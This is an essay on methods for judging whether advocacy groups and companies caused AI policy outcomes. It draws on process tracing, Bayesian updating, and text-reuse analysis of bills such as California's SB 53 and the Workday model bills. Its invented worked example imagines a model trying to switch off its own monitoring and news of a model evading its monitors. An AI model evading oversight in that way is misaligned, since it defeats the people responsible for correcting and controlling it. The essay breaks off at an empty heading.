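Preference attainment, which Dür and his co-authors used, needs no testimony. Its main flaw is that it credits a group that merely agreed with the winning side. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and SB 53 became law, so Anthropic gets a full score, as would a company that had sent the governor a supportive letter an hour before he signed. Groups also score higher for modest requests. A group that asks for a total ban and gets a strict licensing regime scores worse than one that asks for a voluntary code and gets it, even if the campaign for a ban made licensing look moderate. A group that keeps a bill it opposes from becoming much worse is still counted as having lost.

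Tracing the process comes closest to measuring influence itself, because the investigator examines what the group did and who responded. But this method can detect influence only where there are records, and a group can have influence without acting, as when officials drop a proposal because they expect companies to object. An investigator who starts from one organisation and works forward will also tend to conclude that it influenced the outcome.

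### Groups choose their fights

All these comparisons suffer from selection bias, because groups consider the likely result when deciding where to lobby. Suppose some bills have an 80 per cent chance of passing without a campaign, others have a 10 per cent chance, and a campaign adds ten points to either. If advocates work only on the easy bills, 90 per cent of the bills with campaigns pass and 10 per cent of the rest do, so campaigning appears to add 80 points instead of ten. If they work only on the hard bills, the figures are 20 and 80 per cent, and campaigning appears to lower the chance of passing by 60 points.

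Advocacy groups are drawn to bills that are already moving because funders like victories. Companies, however, often spend most when they fear losing, and one that spends heavily and loses may still have avoided a worse defeat. The weak correlations between money and success therefore don't prove that money has little effect. Baumgartner and colleagues add that past lobbying has already shaped existing policy, so a powerful industry may have won most of what it wanted before researchers began measuring.

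### Access and influence

Random assignment is the surest way to avoid selection bias. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, used it in an experiment with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group that wanted support for a bill to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013, the group emailed 191 congressional offices, all from one party, to request a meeting with about a dozen of the group's local members, all of whom had given money to political campaigns. The emails described these members as donors to a randomly chosen third of the offices and as constituents to the rest.

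Eight of the 64 offices that heard about donors (12.5 per cent) offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, against three of the 127 others (2.4 per cent). These counts are small, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but a gap that large would rarely arise by chance. The chance of getting any meeting barely differed (48 and 43 per cent), so being a donor mostly affected how senior the listener was.

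The experiment can't show whether access changed what legislators did. Only nine of them went on to co-sponsor the bill, in equal proportions in the two groups, and some of the nine came from offices that had never answered the emails. Congress never voted on the bill. Donors also may not get greater access in every setting. Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, ran an experiment with freedom-of-information requests to municipalities in five American states and found no evidence that donors had greater access. The two results may both be right, because answering a records request is more routine than giving up half an hour of a chief of staff's day.

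*Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*, a study of foreign lobbying, argues that access has little value in itself but gives lobbyists a chance to influence how bills are drafted and amended. Because access makes influence possible, evidence that a group had access should raise the starting probability a little, and evidence that it had none should lower it more.

### Who is heard on AI

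*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. The paper's own list classes eight of the witnesses as industry alone and gives another five a partial or former industry label, so Leach's description of the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry is somewhat too strong. One of those five is William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who appeared at a hearing devoted to insiders' perspectives.

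Leach identifies three ideas that ran through the hearings: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable and that American companies are building it in the national interest. She argues that senators adopted these ideas from industry. The quotations show that both groups held them, but are weaker evidence of who persuaded whom. Senator Cory Booker said in the first hearing that there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle", and the Nvidia executive whom Leach quotes using the same image spoke in the third. Senators also choose their witnesses, and may choose people who think as they do. Leach doesn't compare what the witnesses asked for with the contents of any later bill, so the study is evidence about access and shared assumptions, but not about whether testimony changed a law.

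Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied written responses to 40 federal agency requests for comment on AI, all of which had led to some government response. They kept 2,664 substantial comments out of 13,698. Businesses supplied less documented evidence than other organisations. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses, and universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate.

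This counts against the theory that companies influence regulators by swamping them with technical material, but not against industry influence in general, since a company whose executives can meet an official in person has less need to submit such material. The researchers say they have no measure of outcomes because many of the requests have not yet led to regulation. They also left out mass-comment campaigns and anything under two pages, most of it from individuals, so their data can't show the effect of public pressure.

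When an agency cites an AI group's comment in a final rule, it shows that someone read the comment, but the comment may not have changed the rule. Tran and colleagues cite work by Alexander Love on 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to protect themselves in court.

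### From the research to a starting range

In an evaluation after the fact, the change has already happened, so the evaluator needs to estimate how likely it was with the campaign and how likely without it. The formula from the previous section, 1 − p/q, converts these two chances into a probability that the campaign was needed. The 30 or 40 per cent of issues on which policy changed should not be used as the probability that a campaign worked. The table applies the formula to the two-year estimates by Baumgartner and colleagues.

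| What differs | Chance of change without it (p) | Chance of change with it (q) | Probability that it was needed, if change came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challengers have a strong position in resources instead of a weak one | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| The administration is not defending existing policy | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| The administration is pushing for change | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.83 |

These figures are rough because selection affects every row. If resources went to proposals that were going to pass anyway, 0.47 is too high, and if they went to the hardest fights, it is too low. The 0.47 figure also describes the combined resources of everybody on one side. A single organisation usually matters less, since its allies would have carried on without it. If the side's chance would have fallen from 0.32 to 0.27 without the organisation, the probability that it was needed is 0.16. If the chance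 would have fallen to 0.22, that probability is 0.31.

A starting probability of about 10 to 40 per cent therefore seems defensible for one active group in a broad coalition behind an AI law. The lower end suits an organisation that signed letters and held meetings, and the upper end suits one that drafted the bill or recruited its author. A low figure doesn't rule out a real contribution. The evaluator should write down the range before reading any press releases.

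Claims about insiders often depend on two steps. For Leicht's story to be true, Sunak's backing must have been necessary for the institute, and the meetings must have been necessary for his backing. The American figure for a supportive administration suggests a probability of about 0.8 for the first step. No study here gives a number for the second. If an evaluator guessed 0.3, the starting probability for the whole story would be about 0.24 (0.8 × 0.3), well below what one would guess from how natural the story sounds.

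The right starting probability for AI could be higher or lower than these rates. Most of the 98 issues concerned established programmes, with settled opponents and decades of earlier bargaining. In a new field, fewer groups have organised and many legislators have not yet taken a position, so an early briefing or draft may have more effect than it would on farm subsidies. This would justify a higher starting probability for work done in, say, 2022 or 2023 than for the same work now. But fast change in the technology, and the alarming events that come with it, also make it more likely that a government would have acted without any campaign, which lowers the probability that any one group was needed. The American data apply even less well to company pledges and summit declarations, which a handful of people can agree to in weeks.

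For those cases the evaluator should use a wider range, perhaps 5 to 50 per cent, and write down the reasons for it. The evaluator can then work through the evidence twice, starting once from each end of the range. If both answers are that the group probably mattered, or both are that it probably didn't, the conclusion doesn't depend on which starting point in the range was chosen.

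## Testing rival explanations against the traces they leave

Only evidence from the case itself can narrow a starting range of 10 to 40 per cent. The usual way to gather and weigh that evidence is process tracing, which means testing explanations of a single case against the traces each would have left at each step. Andrew Bennett compares it to detective work in *Process Tracing for Program Evaluation*. A detective reasons forward from the suspects and backward from the crime, and an evaluator can likewise trace the effects of a campaign forward or work back from a signed law.

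### From suspects to traces

In an invented case, a state AI bill gains a clause between two drafts that requires developers to report any attempt by a model to switch off its own monitoring. A research group had sent a memo proposing such a clause to the aide who drafts the bill, and the group now says the clause exists because of the memo.

The evaluator first lists the rival explanations. Bennett suggests looking for them in the programme's account of how it works, in what other participants and reporters say, in existing theories about similar outcomes, and in a standard list of complications, such as outside events and other organisations working towards the same goal. In AI policy, the evaluator can also check that the list covers insider work, outside pressure, the decision-maker's own interests and events.

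The evaluator then writes out each explanation as a chain of steps. *Applying Process Tracing in Five Steps* (Punton and Welle, 2015) adapts a method by Derek Beach and Rasmus Brun Pedersen in which every step specifies who did what and directly causes the next. "The memo influenced the bill" is too vague to test, but "the aide read the memo before writing the clause" can be tested. The evaluator lists the evidence each chain should have left behind.

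| Explanation | Chain of steps | Traces to expect |
|---|---|---|
| The memo | The group sends it, the aide reads it and writes the clause from it, and the legislator keeps the clause | An email that predates the draft, notes on the memo, similar content in the draft |
| The aide's own plan | The aide decides on the clause before the memo arrives and writes it later | An earlier outline that already contains the clause |
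| A company's request | A company proposes the clause in place of a stricter one, and the aide agrees | A record of a meeting, a marked-up draft, the stricter clause disappearing at the same time |
| An incident | News of a model evading its monitors alarms the legislator, who asks for a clause | A request dated just after the news, mentions of the incident in speeches |

The evaluator collects evidence only after this step. Oxfam's *Process Tracing*, a draft protocol for evaluating the charity's campaigns, calls for a "causal story" of this kind for every rival explanation, with a note of what one would expect to find if it were true and if it were false. Each explanation also needs an equally thorough search for evidence. Bennett says researchers commonly investigate their favoured theory in depth and give the others a cursory look. An evaluator who interviews six members of the research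 group and nobody at the company will find more traces of the memo, whether or not it caused the change.

Punton and Welle warn that the evidence for a chain is only as strong as the evidence for its weakest link. When several links are doubtful, the case for the whole chain is weaker still. If each of four steps has an 80 per cent chance of being true, and the steps are independent, there is only a 41 per cent chance that all four are true. But the memo may still have had an effect even if one link is false. The aide might never have opened it, while the legislator heard its main idea from a journalist who had. The evaluator would have to test that second chain separately.

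### Four tests

Stephen Van Evera, in a 1997 guide for political science students, gave tests of evidence the names that evaluators still use. Bennett and Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, helped make the tests a standard set of four. The tests differ in whether passing confirms an explanation and whether failing eliminates it. The examples here test the claim that the memo caused the clause.

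| Test | If the explanation passes | If it fails | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Slightly more likely | Slightly less likely | The aide went to the group's seminar on monitoring that spring |
| Hoop | Still possible, but not confirmed | Eliminated | The aide had the memo before writing the clause |
| Smoking gun | Confirmed | Still possible | A comment beside the clause in the draft reads "taken from the memo" |
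| Doubly decisive | Confirmed, with its rivals eliminated | Eliminated | The aide kept a complete log of where every clause came from, and the entry for this one lists only the memo |

Few aides keep such a log. BetterEvaluation, an online guide to evaluation methods, notes that doubly decisive evidence is rarely available in practice.

"Confirmed" and "eliminated" are also ideals that actual tests may fall short of. Mahoney (2012) points out in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences* that every test relies on a general rule from outside the case. The hoop test in the table relies on the rule that nobody can use a memo they haven't received. If a colleague had summarised the memo for the aide over the phone, the rule would be wrong and the test would eliminate a true explanation. When the rule is doubtful, the test provides only straw-in-the-wind evidence.

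Mahoney's main addition was to show that the harder a hoop test is to pass, the more passing it supports an explanation. Passing a test that almost anything would pass means little. *Influencing Policy and Civic Space* (Shephard, Ellersiek and colleagues, 2018), which reviewed evaluations of Oxfam's advocacy projects, found that an insider strategy, meaning persuading officials and collaborating with them, was necessary but not sufficient for changing policy. But 14 of the 15 projects it compared had used such a strategy, so using one was an easy test to pass and hardly separated the successes from the failures.

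The absence of a smoking gun similarly varies in how much it counts. The lack of any note about the memo is substantial evidence against the memo's influence if aides on this committee normally note the source of each clause, but it means almost nothing if they hardly ever do.

### A campaign for free health care in Ghana

Oxfam and several Ghanaian organisations campaigned for Ghana to replace its National Health Insurance Scheme, which they considered unfair and inefficient, with free, tax-funded care. Stedman-Bryce (2013) evaluated the campaign for Oxfam in *Effectiveness Review*, using process tracing. Punton and Welle then used the evidence to illustrate every test except the doubly decisive one, but they did not fully apply the method. The evaluation had followed Oxfam's own variant of process tracing, and Punton and Welle knew of no completed impact evaluation that had used Beach and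 Pedersen's version in full.

The campaign's theory has five steps. Civil society groups coordinate their advocacy, the public learns about the limits of the existing system, the public demands free care, officials come to support it because they want public approval, and the government changes its policies.

The hypothesis about the first link was that the campaign had increased its member groups' capacity to plan and work together. Two pieces of evidence were straws in the wind. The campaign had presented a report on the insurance scheme to its members, who could question the authors, and the range and volume of advocacy grew after the campaign published its own report. The hoop test was whether the groups had already been coordinating. Punton and Welle report little notable coordinated advocacy before the campaign's report, so the hypothesis passed, which ruled out the rival explanation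 that the groups had been working together all along. Their conclusion that the evidence gave "reasonable confidence" seems fair, although it leaves open another rival on their list, that other campaigns were building the same skills at the same time.

The smoking gun concerned a narrower claim, that the National Health Insurance Authority changed how it counted active members because of the campaign. According to Oxfam (2011), the campaign launched its report on 9 March 2011 and put the scheme's coverage at 18 per cent of the population. MyJoyOnline's *NHIA Oxfam report is misleading and mischievous* recounts that the authority's head called the research flawed and said the figure was 62 per cent. Later, at a ministerial conference in Geneva, the leader of Ghana's delegation said the report "was actually very helpful and prompted us to revise our figures". MyJoyOnline reported that the new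 figure was 34 per cent, compared with the 67 per cent the government had previously believed.

Punton and Welle thought it highly unlikely that the delegation would have said this if the report had not influenced it, particularly after the authority had dismissed the same report. The statement was embarrassing because it meant that the government had been overstating coverage by a factor of two. Some caution is needed, though, because the speaker was a senior official of the health ministry, not of the authority that had done the counting. He was also addressing a session on monitoring, with the campaign's coordinator in the room, and went on to describe civil society as helping Ghana's efforts. A dated instruction to recount the members, citing the report, would have been stronger evidence. Even so, it is hard to think of a rival explanation that makes the statement likely.

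The evidence supports crediting the campaign with a revised statistic, but not with free health care. Shephard and colleagues gave the Ghana evaluation the top mark for quality and rated the campaign "somewhat unsuccessful" at changing policy, with a score of 0.25 out of 1. It scored 0.75 for expanding civic space, the room that citizens and their organisations have to be heard. Ghana's president did launch free primary care for all residents in April 2026, fulfilling an election promise, according to the development organisation R4D. Crediting the campaign with that launch would require a new causal chain covering the intervening years, tested against rival explanations by looking for the traces each would have left.

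### Putting numbers on the evidence

The four tests are points on a continuous scale of strength, which Bayes' theorem makes explicit. The odds of an explanation are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 20 per cent chance is odds of 1:4. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how probable that evidence is if the explanation is true, divided by how probable it is if the explanation is false. The rule for combining them is:

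posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are those afterwards.

Suppose the evaluator starts with odds of 1:4 that the memo caused the clause, meaning that the next draft would not have contained the clause without the memo. An unusual phrase from the memo then turns up in that draft. The evaluator estimates the probability of this at only 0.4 if the memo caused the clause, because aides often reword what they borrow, and at 0.05 if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.4/0.05, or 8, which raises the odds from 1:4 to 2:1, a probability of about 0.67.

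In an interview, the aide then explains where the clause came from without mentioning the memo. The evaluator puts the chance of this omission at 0.5 if the memo was the cause, since people forget their sources or prefer not to name them, and at 0.95 if it wasn't. The ratio is 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, which lowers the odds that the memo was the cause to about 1.05:1, a probability of about 51 per cent. The omission is compatible with the memo having been the cause, but it is still evidence against that explanation because it was more likely if the memo wasn't the cause.

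The same arithmetic shows why passing a test and failing it are not equally strong evidence. If the phrase had not appeared, the probability would have fallen only from 20 per cent to about 14. In a hoop test, failure is the stronger evidence. Suppose the chance that the aide had the memo in time is 0.99 if the memo caused the clause and 0.5 if it didn't. Passing raises the probability from 20 to 33 per cent, while failing cuts it to about half of one per cent. If the 0.5 were 0.1 instead, passing would raise the probability to 71 per cent, which illustrates Mahoney's point about demanding hoops.

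The starting estimate matters less when the evidence is stronger. Given the phrase and an interview in which the aide did not mention the memo, someone who began at 10 per cent ends at 32, and someone who began at 40 ends at 74, so they still disagree about whether the memo was probably needed. If the aide had named the memo in the interview (0.5 against 0.05), they would have ended at 90 and 98 per cent.

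### Explicit numbers and their critics

Process tracers have long reasoned roughly like this without writing the numbers down. In *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, Fairfield and Charman (2017) want researchers to make the reasoning explicit. To demonstrate, they replaced the process-tracing tests in Fairfield's earlier research on taxing economic elites in unequal democracies with a Bayesian analysis, which they regard as a better foundation for qualitative research.

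Critics have questioned how to carry out the method and whether its benefits justify the effort. Charman, Fairfield and Bennett (2021) replied with a much more positive view in *Understanding Bayesianism*. The objection about effort is hard to dismiss, because the calculations become long and tedious with several rival explanations and a dozen pieces of evidence. Bennett notes that even the researchers developing the method advise against applying it to everything. He recommends it for the one or few pieces of evidence that best separate the rivals. In *A Set-Theoretic Approach to Bayesian Process Tracing*, Barrenechea and Mahoney offer a more intuitive version in which evidence narrows the range of possible states of the world.

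A more basic objection is that somebody has to invent the probabilities. Fairfield and Charman concede that researchers cannot specify them unambiguously. In the memo example, lowering the chance of the phrase appearing without the memo's influence from 0.05 to 0.02 raises the final probability to 72 per cent, while increasing it to 0.10 reduces the final probability to 34 per cent. But an evaluator who writes that the wording "strongly suggests" the memo's influence has also guessed how common the phrase is, without stating the guess. If the number is stated, a critic can argue that 0.05 is too low and look for the phrase elsewhere. Fairfield and Charman see this as a main use of the method, because it shows exactly where two scholars disagree. Judging either probability separately is also often harder than judging how many times likelier the evidence is under one explanation than under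 the other.

Multiplying ratios can give a badly wrong result when pieces of evidence depend on each other. Suppose two people say that the memo mattered, and each statement would have a likelihood ratio of 3 on its own. If they reached their views separately, the combined ratio is 9 and the probability rises from 20 to 69 per cent. If the second person is only repeating the first, the second statement adds nothing and the probability is 43 per cent. An investigator can avoid this error by asking how probable each new piece is, given the explanation and all the evidence already counted. Bennett therefore advises moving on to a different kind of evidence once more of the same kind is no longer surprising. If weak clues are independent, five with a ratio of 2 each would together raise the probability from 20 to 89 per cent.

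An evaluator who already knows that the phrase appeared can easily believe that the memo was bound to produce it. Writing down the tests beforehand helps prevent this hindsight bias, although Punton and Welle accept that some tests can only be devised after the evidence has been collected. Bennett argues that even evidence found by accident can support the explanation it suggested, as when someone repairing a switch finds an obviously broken part. The evaluator can then test that explanation against different evidence from the same case, as a doctor who suspects a rare illness orders another test for the same patient. For the most important evidence, the evaluator could also ask people who haven't seen it to estimate how likely it was.

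Missing rivals are harder to guard against, because the probability of the evidence "if the explanation is false" is an average over all the other explanations. The figure of 0.05 might be right if the phrase could match only by coincidence. But suppose that, if the memo was not the cause, there was a one-in-five chance that the aide and the research group had both drawn on the same older report, and that this would make the phrase appear half the time. The average is then 0.14, and finding the phrase raises the probability of the memo's influence to 42 per cent instead of 67. Because the calculation cannot reveal a rival that isn't on the list, the evaluator's only protection is to search widely and treat no explanation as certain.

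Causes in politics also work together, whereas Bayesian reasoning needs explanations that exclude each other. Bennett solves this by treating each combination as a separate explanation. A detective with two suspects considers that the first acted alone, that the second did, that they acted together and that neither did it. For the AI clause, the evaluator might start with a 10 per cent chance that the memo alone was responsible, 10 per cent that the memo and an incident were both needed, 30 per cent that the incident alone was responsible and 50 per cent that neither was. If the phrase has a 0.4 chance of appearing in the first two cases and 0.05 in the others, finding it raises the first two to 33 per cent each. The memo now has a 67 per cent chance of having been needed, as before, but the evaluator has learned nothing about whether the incident was needed too. Evidence that the legislator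 asked for such a clause after the incident, but before anyone in the office had seen the memo, would help to settle that. The list would need a separate entry for an overdetermined outcome, in which either the memo or the incident would have been enough.

These percentages measure how confident an evaluator is that something was a cause, not how large a cause it was. Befani and Mayne's *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* describes its version of the method as a way of "increasing our confidence" that a programme had an impact, not of measuring that impact. An evaluator could be 95 per cent sure that a memo produced a clause and still think the memo did little to get the bill passed.

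## Using shared wording as evidence

The phrase shared by the memo and the bill was a made-up example, but AI policy produces plenty of real evidence of this kind. Companies and campaign groups write model bills, which are templates for legislators to introduce, and legislatures publish successive versions of their own bills. Software can search these texts for reuse, meaning the same or nearly the same wording in two documents. A long match is good evidence that two texts are related, but much weaker evidence that whoever wrote the first one changed a policy.

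### How software finds copied text

The simplest method splits both documents into sentences and counts how many words an editor would have to insert or delete to turn one sentence into the other:

similarity = 1 − (insertions + deletions) ÷ (total words in both sentences)

One sentence of California's SB 53, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), begins "The Office of Emergency Services shall review critical safety incident reports". The matching sentence in the Massachusetts Legislature's bill S. 2630, *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025), begins "The attorney general shall review critical safety incident reports". Both continue with the same fourteen words. Changing the 25-word California sentence into the 23-word Massachusetts one requires deleting four words and inserting two, so the similarity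 is 1 − 6/48, or 87.5 per cent.

The score depends on how much text the comparison includes. The two openings alone have eleven and nine words and need the same six edits, so they score only 70 per cent. The score also does not measure meaning. Adding "not" after "shall" in the California sentence would forbid the review that the law requires, yet the two versions would score 98 per cent. The software usually counts characters instead of words, which changes the numbers slightly.

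Comparing whole passages can miss a clause that a legislator has copied from one bill and placed among new material. Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014), in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, therefore used local alignment, a method from genetic sequencing. The program finds a run of ten matching words and extends it outwards, raising the score for each further character that matches and lowering it for each mismatch, until there are too many mismatches to continue. In the Affordable Care Act, the American health care law of 2010, they matched a provision on breaks for breastfeeding mothers at work to one in a failed Senate bill, although the shared text made up only 59 per cent of one section and 55 per cent of the other.

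Someone also has to decide how high a score counts as copying. Two of the researchers and an assistant labelled 3,400 alignments by hand and tested the scores against those labels. At the cut-off they chose, the program found 97 per cent of the policy ideas that two texts really shared, but about a third of the pairs it flagged were false alarms. Most of these were boilerplate, the standard clauses found in all kinds of bills, so the researchers had to train the program further to filter it out. A stricter cut-off would have given fewer false alarms but missed more real borrowing.

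### The ACLU and Brown University study

In January 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University released *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI legislation that included a search for copied text. The study compared 1,804 bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025 (1,564 state and 240 federal) with three model bills. One reportedly came from Workday, a large maker of human resources software. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law published another in December 2023, and the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings together conservative state legislators and businesses, finalised the third in August 2024.

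The researchers called a bill "highly similar" to a template if at least ten of the template's sentences had a match of 80 per cent or more somewhere in the bill. They ignored sentences of fewer than ten words.

| Model bill | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to mid-April) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The closest match was between the Lawyers' Committee template and the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, a bill in the US Senate. They run parallel almost sentence by sentence, except that the bill leaves out the template's part on data security. This is also the case where nobody disputes the source. In *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools*, Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026) write in their summary that the template "explicitly served as the foundation" for the bill. The ACLU was not a neutral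 observer, since it had endorsed the bill and one of its lawyers had criticised Workday's template in the press. But a sceptic can repeat the count, because the bills are public and the rule is explicit.

At most 25 of the 1,804 bills, or 1.4 per cent, resembled one of the three templates. In 2019, USA Today and two partner newsrooms published a search of nearly a million bills on all subjects. They found that over eight years legislators had copied more than 10,000 bills, or about one per cent, almost entirely from model legislation. But the newsrooms looked for templates from many groups and used a stricter test for copying, so the two percentages don't show whether copying is more common in AI policy than elsewhere.

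The Workday results are the most useful for judging influence, because there is also testimony about them. In March 2024 The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* identified six state bills that resembled the company's confidential template. Pham and colleagues largely confirmed this and added a bill from Oklahoma, but Connecticut's bill fell short of their threshold. Their summary doesn't mention this. The testimony is strongest for the Connecticut bill, whose sponsor, Senator James Maroney, told The Record that he had considered Workday's ideas after its executives sent him the model bill. The researchers compared only the latest version of each bill, and Maroney was still revising his in March 2024, so an earlier draft may have contained matching sentences that he later rewrote.

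Bills in Illinois and Rhode Island also resembled the template, but Workday said it had not lobbied on AI in either state. Legislators there may have taken the wording from other legislators. Representative Clyde Shavers of Washington said he had worked with Workday and other technology companies, but he had also spoken to a California legislator whose bill Workday supported.

The dates also make it unclear who influenced whom. Three bills from 2023 match Workday's template, which became public only in 2024. Pham and colleagues say they can't tell whether legislators saw the template privately or the bills shaped it. The same doubt applies to the Lawyers' Committee, since four bills from 2023 match a template it published in December of that year.

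The number of bills resembling Workday's fell from five in 2024 to one in early 2025. The researchers cautiously suggest that press coverage and opposition from advocates may have contributed. If so, this was a success for outside pressure. The opposition has continued, and CWA's *Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace* (2026), a rival template from an American communications workers' union, lists the "Workday Bills" under bad legislation.

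Still, the numbers are too small to be strong evidence. If six bills were equally likely to fall in either year, a split at least as uneven as five to one would happen by chance about 22 per cent of the time, and the 2025 data cover less than four months. Legislators also had a newer text to copy, Colorado's AI law, and at least 20 states proposed bills modelled on it in 2025, according to the news service MLex. Anyone who still liked Workday's ideas after the exposure also had a reason to reword them, which would lower the count without reducing the company's influence.

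### California's frontier law in Massachusetts

S. 2630 is a much fuller case of copying than any of the Workday bills. Its chapter on frontier AI has the same title as California's act and the same definitions, including the thresholds of 50 people killed or seriously injured, $1 billion in damage and 10^26 computing operations. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's analysis for an association of privacy professionals, also describes it as a reproduction of California's text. The bill was filed on 8 October 2025, nine days after Newsom signed SB 53.

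Drafting slips in the bill confirm that California's text came first. The section on a new state innovation fund, which has no counterpart in SB 53, calls its own parts "subsections", while the copied chapter uses California's word, "subdivisions". An employee may report dangers through "the hotline described in this section", but the section describes no hotline. The bill also defines "catastrophic risk" twice, in slightly different words, probably because California keeps its whistleblower rules in a separate labour code and the drafters in Boston put everything into one chapter.

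California's law was therefore almost certainly the source of the wording, but it may not have been the reason Massachusetts took up the subject. The committee that reported S. 2630 was working from an earlier bill by Senator Barry Finegold on AI models and safety. Without SB 53, the committee might have advanced a different text, perhaps a stricter one. In Senator Michael Moore's *Massachusetts Senate Committee Advances Five AI Regulation Bills* (2025), the committee's chair credited "the work of my colleagues on the Committee" for the five bills' balance. For the frontier chapter, that work was mostly choosing and adapting a text, and nobody in California made those decisions. SB 53's sponsors can still claim some credit for the contents of S. 2630, even if they never spoke to anyone in Boston.

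Massachusetts legislators later used the chapter elsewhere. Representative Cusack offered it as an addition to a House bill in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment #166 to H5562*. A later Senate text from the Massachusetts Legislature added a yearly independent audit, which S. 2630 does not require. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reported that in 2026 frontier AI language was before a conference committee and OpenAI was objecting to it. Each addition lowers the similarity score, although the proposal's structure still comes from California.

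### OpenAI's paper and the EU AI Act

If a company asks for a clause to be removed and succeeds, the final law has no shared wording to find, so an investigator has to compare the company's requests with the results. For the TIME article *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) obtained a seven-page paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials in September 2022 and compared it with the version of the AI Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023.

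OpenAI had asked officials to drop an amendment that would have classed generative AI as "high risk" if people could mistake its output for human work. Parliament's text omitted that amendment, as well as earlier wording that suggested general-purpose systems were inherently high risk, which OpenAI had also opposed. The company had wanted exceptions for minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions, and an exemption appeared that an analyst at the campaign group Access Now thought closely met its wishes. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights said OpenAI got what it had asked for.

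OpenAI got what its paper asked for, but that shows only preference attainment, and Microsoft and Google had lobbied to loosen the same rules. Many proposed amendments fail, so the absence of the one OpenAI opposed is almost as likely without the paper as with it, and its likelihood ratio is close to one. OpenAI sent the paper to Commission and Council officials, while the text came from Parliament, so a causal account must also show a link between the two. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 had also changed the debate in the meantime. The exemption for minor uses is the best evidence of the three because the request was so specific, though a dated draft that used OpenAI's own examples would be stronger evidence.

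TIME called Parliament's version the final text, but a last round of negotiations was still to come, so the comparison can at most show influence on Parliament's position.

### What a match leaves open

Two documents can share wording because both drew on a third. SB 53's findings refer to the report of an expert group that Newsom convened after vetoing an earlier frontier AI bill, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explains. According to the law, the major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry practice. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the emerging agreement on such frameworks as a "complex coevolution between governments and companies". If another state requires a framework in similar terms, its drafters may have drawn on SB 53, the expert report or a company's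 own policy.

Boilerplate creates false matches, but filtering it out can remove important provisions. Wilkerson and colleagues count whistleblower protections among the standard clauses that reveal little about a bill's purpose. That may be reasonable for Congress as a whole, but those protections are one of the main provisions of SB 53. An evaluator of AI laws should check the discarded text by hand.

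Sometimes a law shares an organisation's wording because officials asked for it. OpenAI told TIME that it had provided its 2022 paper at the request of European policymakers. If an official has already decided to include a clause and asks a company or research group how to phrase it, that organisation has written part of the law without causing the decision to include the clause. It may still have affected how strict the clause is.

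The most valuable concession to a company may be the removal of a clause. Fortune (2024) reported that Workday endorsed a California bill on automated decisions after legislators removed a provision that let citizens sue. Text matching can find the clauses that Workday's template shares with the bill, but not the removed provision. The order of events also doesn't prove that Workday asked for the change, since other companies would have welcomed it too.

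Most bills also fail, and Pham and colleagues counted bills introduced, not laws passed. A group whose template appears in five failed bills has persuaded five sponsors but changed no rules. The wording of a failed bill may still end up in a later law, though. Wilkerson and colleagues found that 312 of the 432 substantive sections of the Affordable Care Act matched sections of 204 earlier bills, only four of which became law. About a quarter of those bills came from Republicans, all of whom opposed the Act. Representative Carolyn Maloney, a Democrat, said that the breastfeeding provision came from one of her bills, and the matching text supports her claim. The direction of copying was unusually clear for the Act because the bill that became it was about mortgages until the Senate replaced its contents.

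### When officials quote an adviser

CeSIA, the French AI safety centre, counts citations of its recommendations in official documents as one of the main measures of its insider work. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI objects that officials quote language they already found acceptable. A group whose citation count rises may have learned to write what officials want to read, in which case the increase shows that officials have influenced the group.

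CeSIA's experience suggests that officials would accept many measures they never think of including. For example, CeSIA worked on the questions that AI companies answer under the Hiroshima AI Process, a reporting scheme that began at the G7. It says it made sure the questions covered whistleblower protection and the thresholds at which severe risks become unreasonable. Neither topic was radical, but both might have been left out if nobody had proposed them.

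This reply can justify credit for a particular clause, but Alfour is right about the citation count. Suppose officials adopt four of a group's ten recommendations, and three of the four were already in an internal draft. The group can report four citations, but it caused at most one of the clauses. A quotation that changed nothing at the time may still matter later. CeSIA, for example, tells officials that they can safely support a measure because another official document already uses the same framing. To find such effects, an evaluator would have to trace the phrase through later documents.

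### Five checks

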